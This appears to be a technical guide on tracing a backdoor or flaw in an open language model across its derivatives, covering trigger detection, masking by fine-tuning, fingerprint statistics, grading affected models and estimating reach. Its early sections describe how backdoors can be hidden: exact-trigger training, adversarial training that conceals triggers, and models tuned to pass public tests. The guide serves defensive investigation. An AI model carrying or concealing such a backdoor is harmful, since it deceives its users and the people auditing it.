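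Scanning is much harder when only the model's answers are available. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly used a model's answer as its next prompt and found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% when it repeated the same prompt. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding a trigger would take about 138 and 360 iterations, respectively, but the rates varied by model. On Qwen-3, feeding answers back found triggers in 7.0% of iterations and repeating the prompt found none. On clean models, feeding answers back produced two false positives in 1,185 iterations and repeating the prompt produced none in 1,200.

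Confirming a suspected trigger is easier than discovering one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studied backdoors activated by pairs of special markers. The true pair stood out clearly when the researchers included it among 192 candidates, but searches that started from random markers never found it.

Unlike someone scanning an arbitrary model, an investigator tracing a known backdoor has the flawed revision and should run the scanner on it first. If the scanner finds a working trigger, the investigator can try that trigger directly on every candidate. If it misses the known backdoor, a clean result for a candidate is not evidence that the candidate lacks it.

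Scanners also need clean controls that resemble the candidates. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans adapters for image models, trained 120 clean adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones for each type of attack where this was possible. The scanner wrongly flagged none, so the false-positive rate for each type is probably below 2.5%. The amount of training data also affected the raw scores, so comparing a heavily trained candidate with a lightly trained control could produce a false alarm.

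### What a negative result means

If the investigator knows the trigger and the test reproduces the flaw on the flawed revision, no hits in 300 varied trials is good evidence that the candidate shows the flaw less than 1% of the time under those conditions. Otherwise, a clean result is weaker evidence.

**The trigger is unknown.** Testing the model on 300 ordinary prompts can put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves on such prompts, but gives almost no information about how it responds to the trigger. The same is true of 300,000 prompts if none contains the trigger. The trigger need not be a word. In *MetaBackdoor*, it is the length of the input, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message.

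According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), earlier research showed that fine-tuning a model can itself trigger a backdoor. A parent model with such a backdoor would pass every test before fine-tuning, so testing the parent cannot rule out the backdoor in its derivatives.

Guessing triggers works better for some backdoors than others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoor, and Microsoft found much the same. In *ToxScreen*, the names of other presidents activated a backdoor planted with the phrase "Joe Biden" up to 97% of the time. But similar-looking triggers rarely activated the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. An attacker can train a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact, so a clean result from guessed triggers is weak evidence that the model has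 no backdoor.

**Fine-tuning has masked the behavior.** A model may stop showing a flaw without losing what caused it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and privacy, calls information "hidden" when direct questions rarely recover it, and stresses that this does not show the information is gone. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public API. The fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training, which its chat training normally prevented.

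Haselhorst and colleagues point out that in *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. A developer who tries to train a backdoor away and then runs the same test may therefore conclude that the backdoor is gone when it is only better hidden.

To check for masking, an investigator with the weights can lightly fine-tune a copy of the candidate on unrelated data and repeat the test. The investigator should do the same with the repaired revision, because fine-tuning can weaken safety even in a model that never had the flaw. A filter around a hosted candidate may also block the flawed answer, in which case the result applies only to the service as it runs now, not to the same weights elsewhere.

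A discloser may have good reason to withhold the test, such as to avoid publishing a working attack prompt or someone's private data. The investigator can then ask the discloser, or a third party that both trust, to run the test on the candidates and report the number of hits and trials for each model, including the controls. If nobody will run it, the investigator can write a substitute test from the public description, but a model that passes it should remain listed as untested for the disclosed flaw.

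A discloser who publishes the test should keep some equivalent prompts private, as with fingerprint prompts, because a developer can train a model to pass the public ones. A candidate that passes the public prompts but fails the private ones still has the flaw.

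## Deciding which candidates go on the affected list

The searches produce a long list of candidates. Some have documented parents, others merely resemble the flawed model, and only a few have been tested for the flaw. Resemblance is the hardest evidence to use because most of the models that look related in a search of a whole hub will be unrelated.

### False leads in a hub-wide scan

Chen and colleagues counted 1,251,376 models on Hugging Face with no declared relation to any other model. A fingerprint test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 12,500 of them. Another 25,184 models have declared children but no declared parent. An investigator should scan these too, which would add about 250 false positives, because finding one undeclared descendant among them, such as gemma-2b-it, can recover a whole branch of derivatives.

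Only a large benchmark can show that a test's false-positive rate is as low as 1%. Cisco's benchmark had 56 unrelated pairs, too few to rule out a rate of about 5%, which would produce more than 60,000 false leads in a scan. To show that a scan would return fewer than 125 false leads, Cisco would need to test about 30,000 independent unrelated pairs without an error.

It is also hard to be sure that the supposedly unrelated pairs in a benchmark are unrelated. Chang and colleagues compared Nvidia's models with Google's and Meta's, but did not treat those families as verified controls because a developer may not have disclosed a relationship. Some apparent false positives may therefore be real descendants.

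Screening candidates by architecture reduces the number of false leads. If only 40,000 models have the flawed model's hidden size, a 1% false-positive rate gives 400 false leads. But these models are also the easiest to confuse with the flawed one, so the investigator should measure the false-positive rate on unrelated models with the same architecture.

### Calculating the probability of descent

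How much a match means depends on how common descendants were among the models scanned. The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of descendants for each unrelated model:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a match is the test's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Suppose one model in 1,000 descends from the flawed base, so the odds are 1 to 999. The first test finds 93% of descendants and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, a likelihood ratio of 93. The second finds 90% and wrongly matches 1.8%, a ratio of 50. All these rates are invented. In a scan of a million models, the results would be:

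| Stage | Descendants | Unrelated models | Share that are descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Matched by the first test | 930 | 9,990 | 8.5% |
| Matched by both tests | 837 | 180 | 82% |

Requiring both matches makes the list far more accurate but loses 163 descendants, more than twice as many as the first test loses alone.

The prior probability that a model descends from the flawed base matters as much as the tests. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, 39% of the models without a declared parent were derivatives. Llama-3.1-8B's family makes up about 2.5% of declared derivatives. If undeclared derivatives are spread across families in the same way, the chance that a model with no declared parent descends from Llama-3.1-8B is 39% of 2.5%, or about 1%. For a base with four declared derivatives, the chance is about three in a million. These figures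 are rough because the audit covered only popular text-generation models.

| Prior probability | After one match | After two independent matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 82% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Two matches are nearly conclusive evidence that a candidate derives from a very popular base model. When the base is obscure, the same two matches are almost worthless unless the candidate was already suspect for another reason, such as its name.

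A tool's verdicts do not reflect the prior probability of a match. Cisco's kit labels a score above 0.75 a "High-Confidence Match" and one from 0.65 to 0.75 a "Weak Match", whichever base the user is searching for. Chang and colleagues caution that the kit's similarity scores are not calibrated probabilities.

### Why two fingerprints are seldom independent

The 82% is correct only if the second test is no more likely to match unrelated models that the first test wrongly matched than other unrelated models. Fingerprint tests rarely meet this condition because they tend to produce false matches for the same reasons. Chang and colleagues list several reasons models can be similar without a causal link between their weights, including shared architectures, tokenizers, data and training objectives. A developer who copies Qwen's design and tokenizer and trains on Qwen's output could produce a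 model that matches Qwen in several output tests. In Cisco's kit, two of the five weight signals come from the same embedding matrix, so an unusual matrix can affect both.

Suppose the second test wrongly matches 1.8% of all unrelated models but 30% of those that the first test wrongly matched. Its likelihood ratio for models that passed the first test would be 90/30, or 3, instead of 50. The scan would return 837 descendants and 2,997 unrelated models, so a model that matched both tests would have a 22% chance of being a descendant instead of 82%.

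The investigator can measure how much a second match adds by running the second test on models that the first test matched but that are known to be unrelated. If there are too few such models, it is safer to count the two matches as one. Comparing weights and outputs is better than comparing outputs twice, because training on another model's text can make outputs similar without copying any weights. A training log or an exact match between tensors adds more than either comparison, since a similar design would not produce it.

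Failures to match can also share a cause. Heavy pruning changes both a model's weights and its outputs, so if a heavily pruned model fails to match on both, the second result may add little evidence to the first.

### Grading the candidates

Since the evidence varies so much, a list that only labels models "affected" or "unaffected" would hide what its readers need to know. Five grades are enough to separate the main cases:

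| Grade | Evidence needed | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw confirmed by test | The flaw appears in the candidate and the flawed revision, and much less often in the controls | The publisher releases a revision that passes the same test |
| Descent documented but untested | The publisher names the parent, or tensors match exactly, but nobody has run a valid test for the flaw | A valid test, or proof that the model came from a clean revision |
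| Descent inferred | The calculated probability of descent is at least 80%, but there is no document or exact match | A document, an exact match, a valid test or evidence of another origin |
| Not excluded | There is a specific lead, but it is weaker or nobody can check it | A further comparison or a valid test |
| Cleared | A valid test finds no flaw, or dates or weights rule out inheritance of a flaw that spreads only with the files | A new revision, a newly discovered trigger or a second flawed revision of the base |

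The 80% cutoff is a judgment, so whoever publishes the list should state the cutoff and the error rates behind it. Models with no lead shouldn't be graded, because otherwise most of the hub would be listed as "not excluded".

If a candidate has been tested for the flaw, the result takes priority over its ancestry. The Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained on R1's censored answers would be a confirmed case of R1's censorship, although it contains none of R1's weights. If someone disclosed a flaw in Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 would start as "descent documented but untested". If the flaw were in Qwen2.5-14B, Pangu Pro MoE would be "not excluded", because its descent from that model is disputed.

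The "cleared" grade needs the most care because people will stop checking a model that has it. A clean result counts only if the test included enough varied trials and reproduced the flaw on the flawed revision. If the trigger is unknown, a documented descendant stays "untested" however many ordinary prompts it passes. A failed fingerprint match does not clear a model either. If the chance of descent was 50% based on a candidate's name and tokenizer, a negative result from the hypothetical first test would still leave a chance of about 7%.

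Each grade should apply to one commit hash and one flaw. R1-1776 can be cleared of R1's censorship while its quantized copies stay untested. In the invented Heron-7B family, derivative B can be cleared by date if its current weights also predate the flawed commit. D's entry should say that its descent is documented but its base revision is unknown. An adapter such as A needs a separate grade for each base commit it might load.

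### Cisco's evidence standard

Cisco's provenance standard is stricter than these grades about what establishes descent. Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence:

- official documentation in which the releasing organization names the parent and the method of derivation,
- verification of the checkpoint by matching hashes, comparing layers or reproducing the derivation with a script,
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

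Similar names and architectures are not enough to show that a model descends from the flawed base model. Chang and colleagues write that even statistical similarity between weights is "insufficient on its own" to establish descent. A fingerprint match from Cisco's own kit can therefore justify an investigation, but confirming descent takes further evidence.

This rule protects against the shared causes of resemblance, but parts of the standard are hard to apply. Cisco's announcement does not explain how closely two models' layers must match to count as verification rather than mere similarity. "Widely cited" is also a weak criterion, because people may cite a claim to dispute it. Documentation is often unavailable for private derivatives. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that companies rarely keep records of how they alter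 downloaded models.

Cisco labels ambiguous pairs "independent". In the Nemotron study, Chang and colleagues would have left a model unclassified if its name were the only evidence of its origin. Leaving it unclassified is better for tracing a flaw, because a user could mistake "independent" for evidence that the model is safe.

### When to warn people on weaker evidence

Cisco defaults to "independent" and relies on manual review, licensing audits and forensic analysis to catch missed links later. But a search for models with a dangerous flaw is itself the forensic analysis, so a model left off the list may not be checked again.

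The severity of the flaw should therefore affect how much evidence a warning requires. Let p be the probability that a model is affected, M the harm from failing to warn about an affected model, and F the cost of a false warning. Warning has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)F.

Suppose half of all descendants still have the flaw. A candidate with an 8.5% chance of descent then has about a 4.3% chance of being affected, so a warning is worthwhile if a missed case would do more than about 22 times as much harm as a false warning. For a candidate with an 82% chance of descent, a missed case would only have to do more than about 1.4 times as much harm. A backdoor that leaks passwords could easily justify a private warning at 4.3%, but a tendency to give slightly outdated answers would not.

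The cost of a false warning also depends on what the investigator does:

- **Testing a copy privately** costs computing time and staff hours, and nobody's reputation suffers. Even a weak lead can justify it.
- **Warning the publisher privately** may cost the publisher a day of testing. The message should describe the evidence and offer a test, without claiming that the model is a derivative.
- **Naming the model publicly** can drive away users and start a licensing dispute. For a model whose publisher already names the parent, "descent documented but untested" reveals little that is new. For an inferred descendant, the investigator should normally wait for a test or for evidence that meets Cisco's standard.

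Severe flaws are the exception to that last rule. If the publisher doesn't respond and the files are still available and could harm people, a public warning that describes the evidence as unconfirmed may be better than silence. The investigator should save the candidate's files and hashes before contacting anyone.

Sending more warnings also makes each one less useful. If the investigator warned every publisher whose model matched only the first invented test, almost 11 publishers of unrelated models would receive a warning for each publisher of a descendant. Many of those 11 would probably ignore the next warning. Testing the most-used candidates first reduces this problem without discarding the other candidates.

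### Rescanning and expiry

A list of affected models starts to go out of date as soon as the search ends. In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models and 6,190 deletions a week on Hugging Face, a net gain of about 21,100. The hub has kept growing at nearly that rate. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), it took 335 days to grow from one million models to two million, or about 20,900 a week. Hugging Face's *Models*, the site's public listing, showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, which works out to an average net gain of about 19,700 a week since June 2025. If deletions continued at the 2025 rate, developers were still adding nearly 26,000 models a week.

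The growth of the flawed model's own family is a better guide to how often to search. Llama-3.1-8B's cluster gained about 185 declared models a week in spring 2025. If recall in that family was the 68.5% found in the audit, about 85 more undeclared descendants appeared each week. With a scan every four weeks, about 340 would accumulate between scans.

A practical schedule would be:

1. Every day, repeat the metadata search for declared children of the flawed model and its known descendants.
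2. Every week, scan new models that have no declared parent, along with older models whose files have changed. At the 2025 rate, about 19,700 of each week's new models had no declared relation, so a 1% false-positive rate would give nearly 200 new false leads.
3. Repeat the whole scan when someone identifies another flawed revision or a better fingerprint becomes available. When someone discovers the trigger, retest the existing candidates, including the cleared ones.
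4. After 12 weekly scans in a row without a new descendant, switch to monthly scans. If new descendants appear at random, 12 empty scans suggest that fewer than one detectable descendant appears every four weeks. Return to weekly scans if one turns up.

Deleting the flawed base is not a reason to stop, because developers can still upload models made from saved copies.

Existing entries need rechecking too. Chen and colleagues found that 37,685 derivatives, about 7% of the total, had updates to more than their documentation during the 17-week study. At that rate, about 70 derivatives on a list of 1,000 could need rechecking within four months. If a model's weights, template or code changed, its old grade should stay with the old commit, and the new commit should start as untested.

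Publishers also deleted about 1,770 derivatives a week, or 0.3% of those on the hub. A deleted model should stay on the list with its last known hash, since companies that downloaded it may still be running it.

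## Estimating how many deployments and users are reached

A list of affected models does not show how many people use them. Estimates of a flaw's reach often confuse four quantities:

- derivatives of the flawed base,
- downloads, the requests for their files that a hub counts,
- running deployments, the services and devices that run one of these models now,
- people served by those deployments.

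One can be large while another is zero. Suppose a bank downloads one derivative of a flawed base and builds it into its app, while a student's script keeps downloading another derivative to test some code:

| | Derivatives | Downloads | Running deployments | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Student's script | 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ranked the two models by downloads would warn the student first.

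### Estimating the number of derivatives from two lists

An investigator knows how many derivatives the search found but not how many it missed. Capture and recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose a metadata search finds 8,000 declared derivatives of a flawed base and a scan of weights finds 6,000 derivatives, with 4,000 on both lists. The metadata search therefore found two thirds of the models that the scan found. If it also found two thirds of all derivatives, the total is 12,000. The general formula is

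N = n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of models on both. The two lists contain 10,000 different models, so about 2,000 derivatives are on neither.

With lists this long, chance adds little error. The standard error is

√(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m³),

or about 77 models, which gives a 95% range of roughly 11,850 to 12,150. But this range is correct only if being on one list does not make a model more likely to be on the other.

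That condition fails if both lists favor popular models. Publishers of popular models may fill in metadata more carefully, and an investigator with limited time may scan the most-downloaded models first. These invented figures produce the same two lists from a family of 15,000:

| Group | True number | Declared | Found by scan | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
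| Obscure | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total | 15,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The overlap consists mostly of popular models, which both searches find easily. This makes the searches look more complete than they are, so the formula gives 12,000 derivatives, which is 3,000 too few. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 5,000 and 10,000. An investigator should therefore divide the models by download count before making the estimate. This removes the bias only if the models within each group are about equally easy to find.

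False matches raise the estimate. If 1,000 of the scan's 6,000 models were unrelated to the base and had no declared link to it, the correct estimate would be 8,000 × 5,000 / 4,000, or 10,000, instead of 12,000. The investigator should remove doubtful matches before calculating the estimate, or estimate how many there are.

The scan also has to include models that declare the flawed base as their parent, because the formula only works if the scan and the metadata list overlap. A random sample of these models is enough to estimate the scan's recall. Adapters uploaded alone, which a weight scan cannot find, and off-hub derivatives need separate counts.

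### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A model can have dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts requests for only certain ones. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the usual one is "config.json", though some software libraries use others, such as an adapter's configuration file. Every GET request, which fetches the file, and every HEAD request, which asks only for information about it, counts as a download. For GGUF models, requests for every GGUF file count, so someone who copies a repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads.

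Automated builds can inflate download counts. Many developers test software on a temporary machine that starts empty and downloads the model again each time. A project that runs such a test 200 times a day would add about 6,000 downloads a month without adding any users. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that the automated tests for vLLM, the serving program, download OPT-125M, a small language model that few people use.

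Caching can raise or lower the download count. A server that loads a saved copy without contacting the hub adds nothing, but one that first checks for a newer version may send a HEAD request and add a download each time it restarts. Mirrors (copies on other sites) and copies on a company's internal storage hide use completely. Custom software that fetches only the weight files may also leave the counter at zero, according to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*.

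Other causes of noise include VPNs, virtual machines whose addresses change, and the later removal of spam downloads, according to *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite's discussion post from Hugging Face's research-data group. Hugging Face also warns researchers that download counts are less reliable for detailed rankings and absolute comparisons.

Even the all-time download count can fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a developer who recorded the counts reported that the count for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million on 8 June to 18.0 million on 13 June. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10.4% over the same five days. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue. An investigator who estimates new downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next should treat a negative result as a correction to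 the counter.

The publisher of the flawed model may be able to get better data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid add-on that exports a record of every request for an organization's models. Each record contains the type of request, the country, the software used, and a scrambled identifier for the user or, if the user was not logged in, for the internet address. The publisher can use these records to discard HEAD requests, separate likely automated builds, and count different downloaders. The count may still be wrong, because people in one office may share an address and one laptop may use several.

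Hugging Face shows organizations how much data each member has downloaded but not which repositories, revisions or files, so a company can't use these figures to tell whether its own staff downloaded the model.

### How downloads divide between bases and derivatives

In Chen and colleagues' supply-chain data, the 31% of models with a declared parent or child receive 88% of downloads. Models that others build on receive 82%, and derivatives receive 15%. These two shares add up to more than 88% because some derivatives have children of their own.

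Chen and colleagues also divided each chain of descent into three equal parts. Models early in a chain average 469,382 downloads, and those late in a chain average 1,029. The gap between typical models is probably smaller, because a popular base can start thousands of chains and may be counted once for each. Dividing total downloads by the number of models gives about 28,000 downloads per model with children and 500 per derivative.

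A flaw in an original base is therefore likely to reach many more downloaders than one introduced late in a chain. But Chen and colleagues describe the models late in a chain as mostly customized or intended for deployment. If a company publishes its production model and no one else deploys it, the model may serve a million users despite having only a handful of downloads.

Adding a base's downloads to those of its derivatives can also count the same person twice. Someone who runs an adapter normally requests one configuration file from the adapter's repository and another from the base's. Anyone who downloads the base to fine-tune it and later downloads the published result is also counted twice.

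### Five years of download history

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to study the hub's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day, which removes many repeated automated requests. They then excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of downloads. The total is 2.2 billion downloads in the paper's abstract but 1.7 billion in its introduction.

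Most of the study's analysis counts a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. The study argues that outdated software accounts for many later downloads. Without this limit, old text and image models such as BERT and CLIP remain prominent for years. The limit suits research on current trends but not an investigation of a flaw in an old model, because some of the software that still loads the model may be in production.

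One measure of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of developers' squared shares of downloads. One developer with all the downloads would give an index of 1, while ten with equal shares would give 0.1. Before late 2022, the top 100 developers had more than 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60%. Concentration then fell as independent developers began adapting image generators, and rose again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads in the most recent year.

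Among the most-downloaded models, quantized copies' share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in formats for personal computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

Judging by their names, five of the ten most-downloaded models from that year are archived, repackaged or converted copies. One is a compressed copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while Meta's own version is not in the top ten. If that Llama model had a flaw, anyone who counted only the downloads on Meta's page would miss a large part of its use.

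Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of derivatives to the original developer by following declared parent links back to the root model. An investigator could add up a family's downloads the same way, with two changes. Longpre and colleagues followed only the first parent listed for a merged model, so the investigator should follow the others too. When a derivative had no documented parent, they credited its downloads to the derivative itself, so the investigator should add the downloads of any undeclared derivatives that the search found.

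Averages for the whole hub may not fit a particular model. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters, much smaller than most chatbots. The data excludes models that publishers deleted or made private before the researchers collected it, so the historical totals are too low.

### Measures closer to actual use

A service that runs models can count the tokens it processes, which measures actual use more closely than counting downloads. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from many providers, publishes such counts. Its *AI Model Rankings* says millions of developers use the service.

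Token counts can give a very different picture from downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, lists 476.0 million cumulative downloads for Meta's models and 128.2 million for DeepSeek's as of January 2026. But DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens in the report's OpenRouter data that month, while Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. People may still have been using Meta's Llama models, because OpenRouter's data does not include companies that run them on their own servers.

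Price affects the ranking too. In an April 2026 copy of OpenRouter's list, Qwen3.6 Plus was first with 6.27 trillion tokens, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro was second with 1.76 trillion. The Qwen model was free, as were two others in the top five. Longpre and colleagues did not use OpenRouter for their study because it covers a limited range of models and users and favors models that developers cannot easily get elsewhere.

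Estimating the number of users from token counts adds another large uncertainty. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports that MiniMax M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week in February, driven by coding. If each user needed 10 million tokens a week for a coding agent, that would be 245,000 users. At 20,000 tokens a week each for occasional questions, it would be more than 120 million. Both rates are invented, but the first is closer to the use Gülen describes.

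Libraries of models for personal computers, such as Ollama's, publish their own download counts, which Ollama calls "pulls". These counts include local use that Hugging Face doesn't record, but repeated and automated requests inflate them too. Adding them to Hugging Face's total could also count the same people twice.

Company disclosures can be the most direct evidence. If a company confirms that its app uses the flawed model and publishes the app's monthly user count, the investigator does not need download counts. That user count is an upper limit if only some of the app's features use the model. The investigator should also check whether the company counts active users or registered accounts, since many accounts may be unused.

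### From downloads to users: Qwen3.5-4B

We can estimate how many people Qwen3.5-4B and its derivatives served in June 2026 by starting from the model's all-time count. The first range below comes from the forum thread. The others are judgments, and only the second range has some support from hub-wide data. The middle value of each range is the square root of low × high, which suits quantities that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

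| Step | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted downloads of the base | 18.0 million | 18.8 million | 19.7 million | Under 0.1% |
| Multiply to include derivatives and repackaged copies | 1.2 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Divide by downloads per deployment | 500 | 100 | 20 | 23% |
| Multiply to include deployments from mirrors and internal copies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
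| Multiply by the share still running | 10% | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| Multiply by the average number of people per deployment | 2 | 32 | 500 | 68% |

The low value for derivatives and copies is 1.2 because, in the data from Chen and colleagues, derivatives had about a fifth as many downloads as the models others build on. The high value allows for many people running a small model like this one from a quantized copy.

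A personal computer may need to download the model only once, while a server that restarts on an empty machine every day downloads it about 30 times a month. Automated tests add downloads without adding deployments, so the average number of downloads per deployment must be higher than either example might suggest.

Most copies of a 4-billion-parameter model probably serve one person or a small team, but a few large services can dominate the average number of people per deployment. If one deployment in 10,000 serves a million people, that alone adds 100 to the average.

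The middle values give about 580,000 deployments since the model's release, of which 117,000 are still running, and 3.7 million people served. The estimate of people served ranges from about 9,000, using every low value, to 1.6 billion, using every high value. Neither extreme is likely, because all six guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction.

A more useful range comes from combining the steps on a logarithmic scale. For each step, let h be half of log₁₀(high/low). If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric on this scale, the combined half-width is

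H = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₆²).

Here H is 1.46, so the result could be too high or too low by a factor of about 29 (10^1.46). That gives a range of roughly 130,000 to 105 million people. If the investigator is 90% sure of each range in the table, the combined range also has 90% confidence.

The last column of the table is each step's h² divided by the total. The number of people per deployment accounts for about two thirds of the uncertainty, and the number of downloads per deployment for most of the rest. A perfect download count would barely change the result. Knowing the average number of people per deployment would narrow the range to between 550,000 and 25 million.

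The estimate counts a person twice if they use two services built on the model or its derivatives. It also includes people whose copy doesn't have the flaw. To estimate how many people the flaw affects, the investigator can test a sample of the models, chosen in proportion to their downloads, and multiply the original estimate by the share that fail. This assumes that each model's share of downloads roughly matches its share of users, which would not hold for the bank's app in the first example.

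A few large services may have most of the users, so looking for them individually is better than refining the average. The search for off-hub derivatives may already have identified some of them, and the investigator can add up their reported users. The download calculation then has to cover only the remaining deployments, for which a much narrower range, such as 1 to 20 users each, would be reasonable.
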